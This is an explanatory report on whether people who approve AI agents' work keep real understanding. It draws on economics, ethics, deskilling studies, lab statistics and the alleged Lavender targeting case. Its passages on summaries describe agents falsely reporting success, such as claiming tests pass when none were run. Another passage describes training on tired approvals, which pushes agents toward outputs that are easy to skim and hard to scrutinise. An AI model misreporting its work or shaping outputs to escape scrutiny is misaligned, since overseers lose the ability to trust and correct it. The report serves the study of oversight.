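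Reviewers took more than twice as long to decide with the full log as with a short description, and even with the ledger they took longer than the 25 seconds the payments operator has for each payment. The extra information also made them slightly less willing to approve harmless requests. Even when the screen showed every fact in its most helpful form, they approved about a quarter of the requests that broke the rules. Half the requests in the study were forbidden, and reviewers might do worse at work, where such requests are much rarer.

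The ledger made no difference in the hardest cases, which involved a dependency across several steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain a chain of files. They propose adding a diagram or a step-by-step account.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements, whereas real monitoring software makes mistakes. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software recognised 107 of 120 requests that broke the rules. It missed seven and classed six as unknown because it lacked evidence. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the ledger might approve those seven more readily than without one. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

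### What separates a useful summary from a harmful one

How much an operator can learn depends heavily on who writes the summary, since an agent's own report will probably repeat its mistakes and a separate recorder's won't necessarily. More text from a model doesn't always help. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked an AI's answers against a source document with people who also had a model's explanation. The explanation made people trust the AI more and accept its answers more, and was associated with poorer detection of its errors.

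A model can still be a useful checker if it compares the report with the record. Yang and colleagues built one that found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in agents' reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Its instructions were based on the kinds of false claim they had already identified, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version. When they simply asked the same underlying model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%.

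Claims in a summary also need links to evidence, and a claim about an outcome needs different evidence from a claim about an action. A link to the edited file is enough to support "I changed the login page", but "The login page now works" needs a link to the check that showed this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that has no such check in the log. The developer who read "All tests pass" would then have known at once that the agent had not run any tests.

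Links help only if they lead to the right evidence and someone examines it. One participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Links are also easiest to provide for what the agent did, but its error may be that it never opened a relevant page.

A summary should therefore include what the agent did not find or check. Another participant ranked the checklist of requirements above the other displays because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the others conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". Hossain and colleagues likewise keep "unknown" separate from both "allowed" and "violation". They suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing, since blocking them all can prevent the agent from completing legitimate tasks. When they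 withheld part of the record from the monitoring software, blocking every unknown case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%.

The summary of the payments batch, "all 50 invoices match their orders", fails on each of these points. The payment software wrote it about its own work, it doesn't link to any invoice, and it doesn't mention that nobody compared the account numbers. A better summary would take the account numbers from the bank's payment file, link each one to the scanned invoice, and include the line "account numbers not checked: 50". From that line, the operator would know what to check before approving the batch, though not which payment was going to a stranger.

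## How can someone keep the authority to decide but lose the ability to judge?

The payments operator can refuse any batch, no matter how little information the summary contains. An operator who gets less and less information can therefore keep the right to refuse long after they can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Economists described the same problem in companies decades before anyone had to supervise an AI agent.

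### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Whoever has the information tends to hold real authority. Shareholders have rights over a company's board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them.

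Their model has a principal, who is in charge, and an agent, which in economics means anyone who acts on another's behalf. There are several possible projects, which all look alike at first. Some would do serious damage, so a principal who knows nothing about them would not pick one at random. The principal learns the projects' value with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

A principal who knows the projects chooses the best one, worth B. If only the agent knows, the agent recommends a personal favourite. In a simple version of the model, this is also the principal's favourite with probability α and is otherwise worth nothing to the principal. The principal accepts it, since something worth αB on average is better than no project. If neither of them knows, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, the principal can expect:

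payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the agent is an automated system that always has a recommendation, so e = 1:

| Chance that the person in charge understands the choice (E) | Payoff if the system's choice suits them 95% of the time (α = 0.95) | Payoff if it suits them half the time (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995B | 0.95B |
| 0.1 | 0.955B | 0.55B |

A person in charge who loses most of their understanding is worse off by 0.04B in the middle column and by 0.4B, ten times as much, in the right-hand one. Their formal authority is the same throughout, because they can always overrule the system. The loss of understanding therefore does little harm until the system's choices stop suiting them, and before then they see hardly any sign of it in the results.

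An operator can even have good reason to stop maintaining their understanding. In the model, raising E is worth (1 − eα)B per unit, so the principal has less reason to stay informed as the agent gets better. Suppose that e is 1 and that raising E from 0.1 to 0.9 would take time worth 0.1B. When α is 0.95, the effort gains only 0.04B, less than the time is worth. If α then falls to 0.5, the same effort would gain 0.4B, but the principal has to know that α has fallen. Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows α. A real operator has to estimate it, largely by examining recommendations, and had good reason to stop examining them when α was high.

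Aghion and Tirole also show that principals lose real authority when they have too many decisions to make or too little time for each. The payments operator has both problems. In a company, the loss is partly offset because a subordinate who expects little interference has more reason to look for good projects. This incentive does not apply to payment software, so an overloaded operator loses control without getting that benefit.

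The model fits automated systems imperfectly. In the model, α measures how far two people's interests coincide, and an agent who knows the projects makes no mistakes about them. Software can make such mistakes, so α also has to cover errors when the agent is software.

In this model, an uninformed principal accepts every recommendation because even a poor one does no harm. If an unsuitable choice instead does harm L, accepting blindly is better than refusing only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L. The harm must therefore be less than 19 times the benefit of a good choice when α is 0.95, and less than the benefit itself when α is 0.5.

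Aghion and Tirole note that when some projects are harmful, even an uninformed principal can use formal authority by refusing to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful ones. This works only with what they call hard information, which the principal can verify, such as a scanned invoice showing the account number. A claim like "All 50 invoices match their orders" is soft information, which the principal can treat only as a suggestion. Operators who cannot judge a recommendation can therefore still demand proof, as long as they have a way to ask for it besides answering yes or no.

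### What control requires besides a veto

The model describes what an uninformed principal loses in payoff, while philosophers have asked what a person needs to count as being in control at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may be able to affect one part of a process but lack the information or options that matter. They developed their account for autonomous weapons, where many governments had endorsed "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for such control.

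The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts they depend on, so that it would behave differently if those facts changed in a way that mattered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Payment software fails in the same way if the company wants to pay only the supplier it owes, but the software pays whenever an invoice matches an order, even if someone has changed the account number.

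Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Because no one person meets both requirements, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

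The commanders in this example have kept their authority but lost the ability to judge. Yet a well-informed engineer who accepts responsibility could satisfy the tracing condition while the person at the screen understands very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this problem with an example about pilots, who cannot inspect every part of an aircraft and have to rely on engineers and mechanics. Pilots still have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult.

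In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively. The first is causal power, meaning the ability to change what happens. An option that only seems to change the outcome, such as a broken stop button, does not provide it. The second is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to tell when and how to act. The other two are self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the job. All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the risk.

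An operator who approves payments from summaries can be honest, alert and able to block any batch, and still not know which batch to block. This operator meets three of the four conditions but lacks the understanding needed to judge the payments. Giving the operator more power to stop payments or hiring someone more conscientious would not provide that understanding.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this view, an operator who could not have known about a bad payment is not responsible for it, even if they approved it. People who are to blame for their own ignorance are an exception. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare them to a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink. An approver who had the records and the time to read them, but chose not to, is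 in a similar position.

Operators may sense that they lack control, but such feelings are an unreliable guide. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who did. In Yan's study of permission rules, however, two groups felt about equally in control, although one blocked far fewer of the excessive actions.

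### Approving an output without knowing its grounds

Sterz and colleagues leave open how anyone could tell from a record of approvals whether the approver understood anything. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, approaches this problem by distinguishing two uses of language between a person and an AI agent. Cybernetic language gets something done, and succeeds when the world comes to match the words. Epistemic language conveys understanding, and succeeds when the words are true and the listener can check that they are. Lumbroso is concerned about text that looks like an explanation but serves only to obtain approval.

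An agent might report, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." The wording would be the same whether the agent was giving an honest account or trying to avoid further questions. The report is more useful if the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. A reviewer can check that reason and see what would have made the other choice right.

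Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning that the approver would have said yes whatever the request contained. How long the approver took doesn't matter, since a one-word approval can follow careful thought. The definition closely resembles the tracking condition, applied to the person instead of the machine. If the operator would have approved the £400 payment with any account number on the screen, their approval gives no protection against a wrong one.

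The proposed remedy is to state, with each consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. Lumbroso gives an example from a software tool that frees disk space. A draft recommendation to switch off one of the tool's settings was based on the premise that the setting was on by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that it had been off since 2022, so the people who had drafted the recommendation withdrew it. The mistake could be discovered because they had written down their reason.

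An agent can also invent a plausible condition, so Lumbroso suggests a test. A reader who sees only the agent's record predicts whether a particular change to the task would reverse the agent's choice. The same model then does the task again from the start, with and without the change. Correct predictions show that the record describes what the choice depends on, though not that the choice was right. How well agents' records would do on this test is an open question. The test measures whether the grounds for the choice were available to the operator, who may not have read them.

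A person's reasons for a decision can be as hard to recover as a machine's. In Virginia, judges sentencing nonviolent offenders saw a ticked box if a risk score marked someone as suitable for an alternative to prison. They could follow or ignore this recommendation without giving a reason. A study by Stevenson and Doleac, which Lumbroso discusses, found that at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants. The judges were using their discretion rather than rubber-stamping the recommendation, but nobody could see the disparity in a single case. Lumbroso accepts that a duty to give reasons might not have narrowed the gap, because people can find reasons for decisions they have already made.

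### Who gets the cover and who gets the blame

An approval that adds no judgement can still change how other people treat the system. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight, and argued that most research shows people cannot reliably provide it. A requirement that does not work can still make a controversial algorithm acceptable, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The policy then does harm by giving a false sense of security about tools that might not have survived scrutiny on their own.

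There is strong evidence that people are unreliable overseers, though they are not useless. In Yan's study, people who approved each action stopped most of the excessive ones. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to prove because it depends on what governments would have done without the requirement. Cigna's defence that doctors used its denial system is a private-sector example of the same reasoning. The court did not accept that defence, so a human signature does not always protect an organisation as it expects.

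Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This would move the main judgement from a frontline worker looking at one case to an institution that can examine the whole system. The process would still need people who understand the system well enough to write the justification and to find fault with it.

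When an overseen system fails, the person who approved its decisions is easy to identify. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people may then assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Memex's column *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber car.

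If the operator takes the blame, the organisation has less reason to pay for the time, evidence and training the operator needs to judge. Blame can also push operators towards approval. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may let its output stand if they doubt they could explain their objection. An operator with a vague but correct suspicion about a payment will probably have this doubt, because they lack the information needed to explain the suspicion.

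An operator who takes the blame may still be partly at fault. Sterz and colleagues allow that several people can be responsible for the same risk. If a manager sets an impossible quota and an employee falsely certifies having read every file, both have done something wrong. The idea of a crumple zone is a reason to investigate what the operator could have known and done before deciding how much blame they deserve.

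### The reported approval of targets in Gaza

The most serious allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham based his investigation of it on accounts from unnamed intelligence officers. According to the passage published by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target checking that the person was male.

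According to the same sources, whose accounts Fortune (2024) reported but could not verify, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list at one point contained as many as 37,000 people. The sources also said intelligence officers knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 90% accuracy means that one in ten people listed was not a militant, the full list would have included about 3,700 non-militants. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man. In Lumbroso's terms, the approval would have depended on the content of the recommendation only through the target's sex, which had little to do with whether the person was a militant.

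The Israeli military (IDF) denied this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The IDF also said its procedures call for an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected collateral damage of each strike.

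The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but only partly over how people used it. The IDF describes what its rules required, while the officers describe what they say happened, and an army's staff may not follow its rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and asks what happened after the machine's initial screening, particularly whether anyone analysed and vetted the targets before passing them on for a strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the systems, but interprets the evidence as pointing to a use of AI that favoured speed over accuracy.

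Records of what intelligence the analysts opened, how long they spent on it and how often they rejected a name would do much to show whether the officers are right. If they are, people with full authority to refuse a target had almost no basis for doing so. The economic argument for following a better-informed adviser would not excuse them, because it assumes that a poor recommendation does no harm. An approver who cannot tell whether a target is lawful has a strong reason to refuse until somebody provides evidence.

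### Relying on experts one cannot check

The main objection is that people in charge often approve things they cannot judge. A minister signs off a dam without checking the engineers' calculations, and a hospital director approves a scanner without understanding its physics. If this is acceptable, requiring an operator to understand payment software seems unfair.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, accepts that nobody fully understands a large computer system and that organisations have always divided knowledge among people. But Dykstra argues that AI agents differ from human experts, around whom institutions have spent centuries building safeguards. Experts can be questioned, sued or struck off. They work slowly enough for meetings and audits to keep up, and they often say when they are unsure. AI agents work much faster and sound about equally confident whether or not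 they have good grounds. Anyone who can influence the documents an agent reads may be able to steer it.

The minister can assess the engineers without being able to judge their calculations, by looking at the dams they have already built, asking another firm to check the design, and making sure somebody is liable if the dam fails. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these safeguards can keep α high, or show that it has fallen, without the minister having to understand each decision. It is reasonable to rely on an adviser to the extent that such safeguards exist and do not depend on the adviser's own word.

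Automated systems can provide an unusually good track record. A company can run payment software on 10,000 old invoices with known answers, which gives it more evidence than it will ever have about a new accountant. But the record applies only to the version tested and to similar invoices. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's excellent advertised record did not help the physicians once the AI began to fail. Dykstra warns that a new model, an edited prompt or a changed setting can invalidate earlier evidence, and suggests introducing such changes as a test and measuring how long the system takes to flag the claims they affect.

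Independent checks are also possible, but someone has to keep them independent. If a coding agent writes a patch, writes the tests for it and summarises the results, Dykstra regards the outcome as polished self-attestation. Tests that existed beforehand and that the agent cannot alter are much better evidence. The payments operator could similarly compare account numbers with a supplier file that the payment software has no permission to edit.

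A second model can easily supply rival advice, but that advice may add little. If two advisers are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong in 10%, and their agreement adds nothing. Dykstra does not count two models with the same prompts, tools, data and incentives as truly independent. Human experts who trained together can also share mistakes, which is one reason to seek a second opinion from outside the firm.

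Liability is the safeguard that software cannot provide by itself, because an AI agent has no licence to lose and cannot compensate anyone. Its developer or the company using it can accept liability, but only if a contract or the law assigns it to them. Otherwise, responsibility is likely to fall on the operator, who is often the person least able to prevent the failure.

A person can oversee work without understanding how it was done. Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile app without knowing its programming language or architecture. Lumbroso could still test whether the app did what its users needed, and the agents supplied screenshots and a reason for each choice. But Lumbroso could only read and question the technical reasons, and someone else would have had to verify them. The method is therefore better at catching faults that show up in use than hidden ones, such as a security hole.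 This is one skilled developer's own account, offered as an illustration, not as proof that the method works.

Dykstra calls an acceptable middle ground "accountable partial understanding". People need to know what their understanding covers and what it assumes, which evidence they can inspect independently, who is responsible, what remains unknown and what they can do about it. They also need to keep this knowledge up to date. Dykstra derives these conditions by argument and illustrates them with three scenarios, but does not test whether they work.

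Under these conditions, the payments operator would need to know that the software does not compare account numbers, who does compare them, where to see the result, how to hold a payment, and who is responsible for the loss if the money goes to a stranger. After the next software update, the operator would also need to know whether any of this had changed. The operator would not need to know how the software reads an invoice.

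## Does long use of automation erode the knowledge that oversight needs?

The payments operator may once have checked invoices by hand and learned which suppliers tend to send the same bill twice. After two years of approving summaries, the operator may have forgotten which suppliers those are, and a colleague who joined last month may never have learned it.

Loss of knowledge is different from a lapse of attention, which ends when the operator looks properly. One way to tell them apart is to give a rested operator a single invoice, say that it contains an error, and allow plenty of time. If the operator still cannot find the error, the problem is missing knowledge rather than inattention. Most of the experiments on supervision and approval lasted a few hours at most, so they are little help in judging what people know after months of delegation.

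### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument on this subject in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails. But people build the skill for those rare, difficult cases by doing the routine work, so automation takes away the practice they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* restates the argument: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to intervene when it matters most.

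Operators can lose a lot of practice this way. Suppose one payment in 1,000 has a stranger's account number. An operator who checks 1,000 payments a day by hand will handle about 250 of these errors in a 250-day working year. One who opens a sample of 100 a day will handle about 25, and one who reads only summaries will handle none. If better software makes the error a tenth as common, the operator who samples will see two or three a year.

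The argument assumes that people gain the skill mainly through routine work. Training can sometimes replace that work, as when pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator. Where it does not, the problem should get worse as staff leave. The first people to supervise a new system have usually done the work themselves, but their successors may not have. A company can therefore run well for years on the skills of its experienced staff, even though new staff no longer learn them.

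### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for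 other factors.

But nobody assigned the doctors or the periods at random, so the season, a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some or all of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory test:

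| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (1 means no change), with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so the Norwegian data make a lasting loss of that size unlikely. A smaller loss is still possible, and the two studies counted different things.

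The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but the trial did not show that they had learned from it. Adjusted for differences between individual doctors, their odds ratio for finding polyps after using the software, compared with before, was 1.03. This result is hard to interpret because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group had also gained an average of about 17 months' experience since the first phase, which might have hidden a loss of skill.

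Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had the software. If the Polish doctors carried this habit into their unassisted examinations, they would have missed adenomas that they could still recognise, and the fall would reflect a change in how they searched more than a loss of knowledge. Alternatively, the Norwegian doctors may have lost some skill and recovered it through practice. A phase of 100 or more examinations could easily hide a dip in the first few.

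### Programmers learning a new tool

Whether newcomers learn a skill is easier to test in a proper experiment, because researchers can start with people who do not have it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

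Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the Trio library. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. People need these skills to check code written by AI.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%, not the 17% it reports. Either way, the effect is large, roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably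 how they learned.

Some people used the AI and still learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of working:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
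| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and took less than three minutes longer than those who delegated everything. People who kept asking the AI to fix and check their code scored lowest. Similarly, Qiao and colleagues found that among developers using coding agents, those who understood least made the most requests for verification.

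These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have been people who learn more anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people failed to learn in the first hour, not what they would know after a year. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because a developer who uses a chat assistant at least has to work out what to ask.

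AI does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests taken without it, and the advantage lasted a week. One likely reason these results differ from the programmers' is that the students had set out to learn a topic, which a chatbot can explain well, while the programmers had been told to finish as fast as possible.

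Longer studies tend to be weaker in other ways. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building web pages, in which those who relied more on AI learned less. But struggling students also tend to ask AI for more help, so the reliance may have been a result of poor learning as well as a cause.

An essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) is often cited on this question. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), people who relied on a language model recalled less, were less mentally engaged and felt less ownership of their essays. Recordings of brain activity also showed weaker connectivity. These effects would be expected in anyone doing less of the work at the time, so they are not evidence that people had lost the ability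 to write. Writing an essay is also a different job from supervising a machine.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi take Bainbridge's argument further. They claim that overseeing AI agents wears away the abilities that the job requires, or in their words, "Oversight degrades the overseer." Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence for its steps varies:

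| Step in the argument | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Overseeing an agent takes sustained attention and knowledge of the task | Well supported |
| People who answer many approval requests check less | Shown within single sessions |
| Long reliance on AI weakens the skills that checking needs | Mixed: a fall in Poland, no lasting fall in Norway |
| People who rely on AI for a new task learn less about it | Shown for programmers over one session, but not for students in another experiment |
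| Overseeing is itself what causes the loss | Inferred |
| Training on tired people's approvals makes agents harder to oversee | A proposed mechanism |

The most doubtful inference is that overseeing agents itself erodes skill. People who use agents usually delegate work and oversee it at the same time, so either could cause a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers gives some reason to blame delegation. Those who accepted the AI's code without question learned little, while those who questioned it learned as much as people who had no AI. A person who checks an agent's work thoroughly still practises part of the skill. The claim is more convincing as a warning about nominal oversight, in which people approve work without examining it.

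The proposed mechanism works through training. Developers often train models on human feedback and treat a user's approval as a sign of success. Suppose a tired overseer approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If training rewards that approval, the next version of the agent will produce plans that are even easier to skim, and the overseer will examine them even less. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as training treats approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of good work.

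Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to think adapting will be harder. But their evidence consists of self-reports and the essay experiment, which only weakly support a claim about lasting effects.

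### Laboratories where staff have stopped reading the code

AI companies are an important test here because their staff delegate so much work to AI, including building the next AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

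Anthropic has since begun to publish figures on research as well as code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the result.

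OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. It says people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Kahn reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

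Some of those researchers doubt that they can keep up. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work. He added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague of Selsam's who posts as roon said there was no real choice but to have one model read another's output, although "people were reading the code" a generation or so of models earlier.

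These remarks come from a few people, and Selsam's are from a personal statement about the risks of AI, so they cannot show how common the problem is. People who no longer write code can still understand it, since senior engineers have always directed work that others wrote. The remarks about failing to understand a breakage or no longer reading code are therefore more worrying than those about no longer writing it.

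The laboratories' statistics do not settle the question either. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, which could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. Anthropic also reports a success rate, for which a model judges a session successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections, so an error that neither the user nor the model noticed could count as a success. Claude has almost certainly improved a great deal, but these figures cannot show whether its supervisors have also become worse at supervising it.

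Outsiders can check only part of this. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Public code provides partial evidence. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 repositories from organisations that develop AI. The share of proposed changes with detectable AI involvement rose from 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026. As the volume of code grew, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They may have been reading less carefully, or the code may have needed fewer comments. Finding out which would require asking the people responsible to explain the code without AI help, as Bodkin and colleagues propose.

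### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill matters for oversight only if oversight needs that skill. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software took over arithmetic and left accountants more time for tax strategy. Few people would want to reverse that. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily look up the correct syntax.

The ability to read code might eventually erode too. An automated reviewer now examines every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat service. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some that people don't. But it would have missed the other two thirds, and people still need to be able to diagnose such bugs when they cause incidents.

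Other skills may grow. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% new kinds of work, such as directing agents. Developers said they had learned new skills and were writing down standards they had previously kept in their heads so that the AI could follow them. These gains are self-reported. Developers may also be unable to check work that they couldn't have done before, like the developer who released a feature in Go without being able to judge Go code.

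Writing specifications and tests may well become the most valuable of these skills. Instead of reading invoices, the payments operator could write a rule that pauses any payment to a supplier whose account number changed in the past month. That rule could catch more fraud than hours of checking. But to write it, the operator has to know that thieves often change a supplier's bank details, and may have learned that by seeing it happen while checking invoices by hand. New skills can therefore depend on old ones, at least until someone writes the old knowledge down.

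Experts who lose some skill may get it back by practising, which is one reading of the Norwegian results, but newcomers have no earlier skill to recover. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* points out that AI is best at the routine features and bug fixes on which junior developers used to learn. If companies hire fewer juniors and those juniors learn less, there will be fewer senior developers to check AI's work. The shortage will take years to appear, because a developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035.

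People may not notice the loss in themselves, according to research that the same paper cites. Shen and Tamkin's programmers seemed to have some idea of it, since those with AI reported learning less than those without. Companies have even less evidence. Fan (2026) observes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. Fan claims only that current measurements cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests taken without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

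## What do laws and official rules require the operator to understand?

An operator who no longer knows enough to check a system may still comply with the law, because some rules require only that a person takes part in a decision. Others require that the person has the power to change the decision, and a few require that the person understands it. Each requirement calls for different evidence. A signature shows that somebody took part, and a list of permissions shows that they could have refused, but neither shows what they understood.

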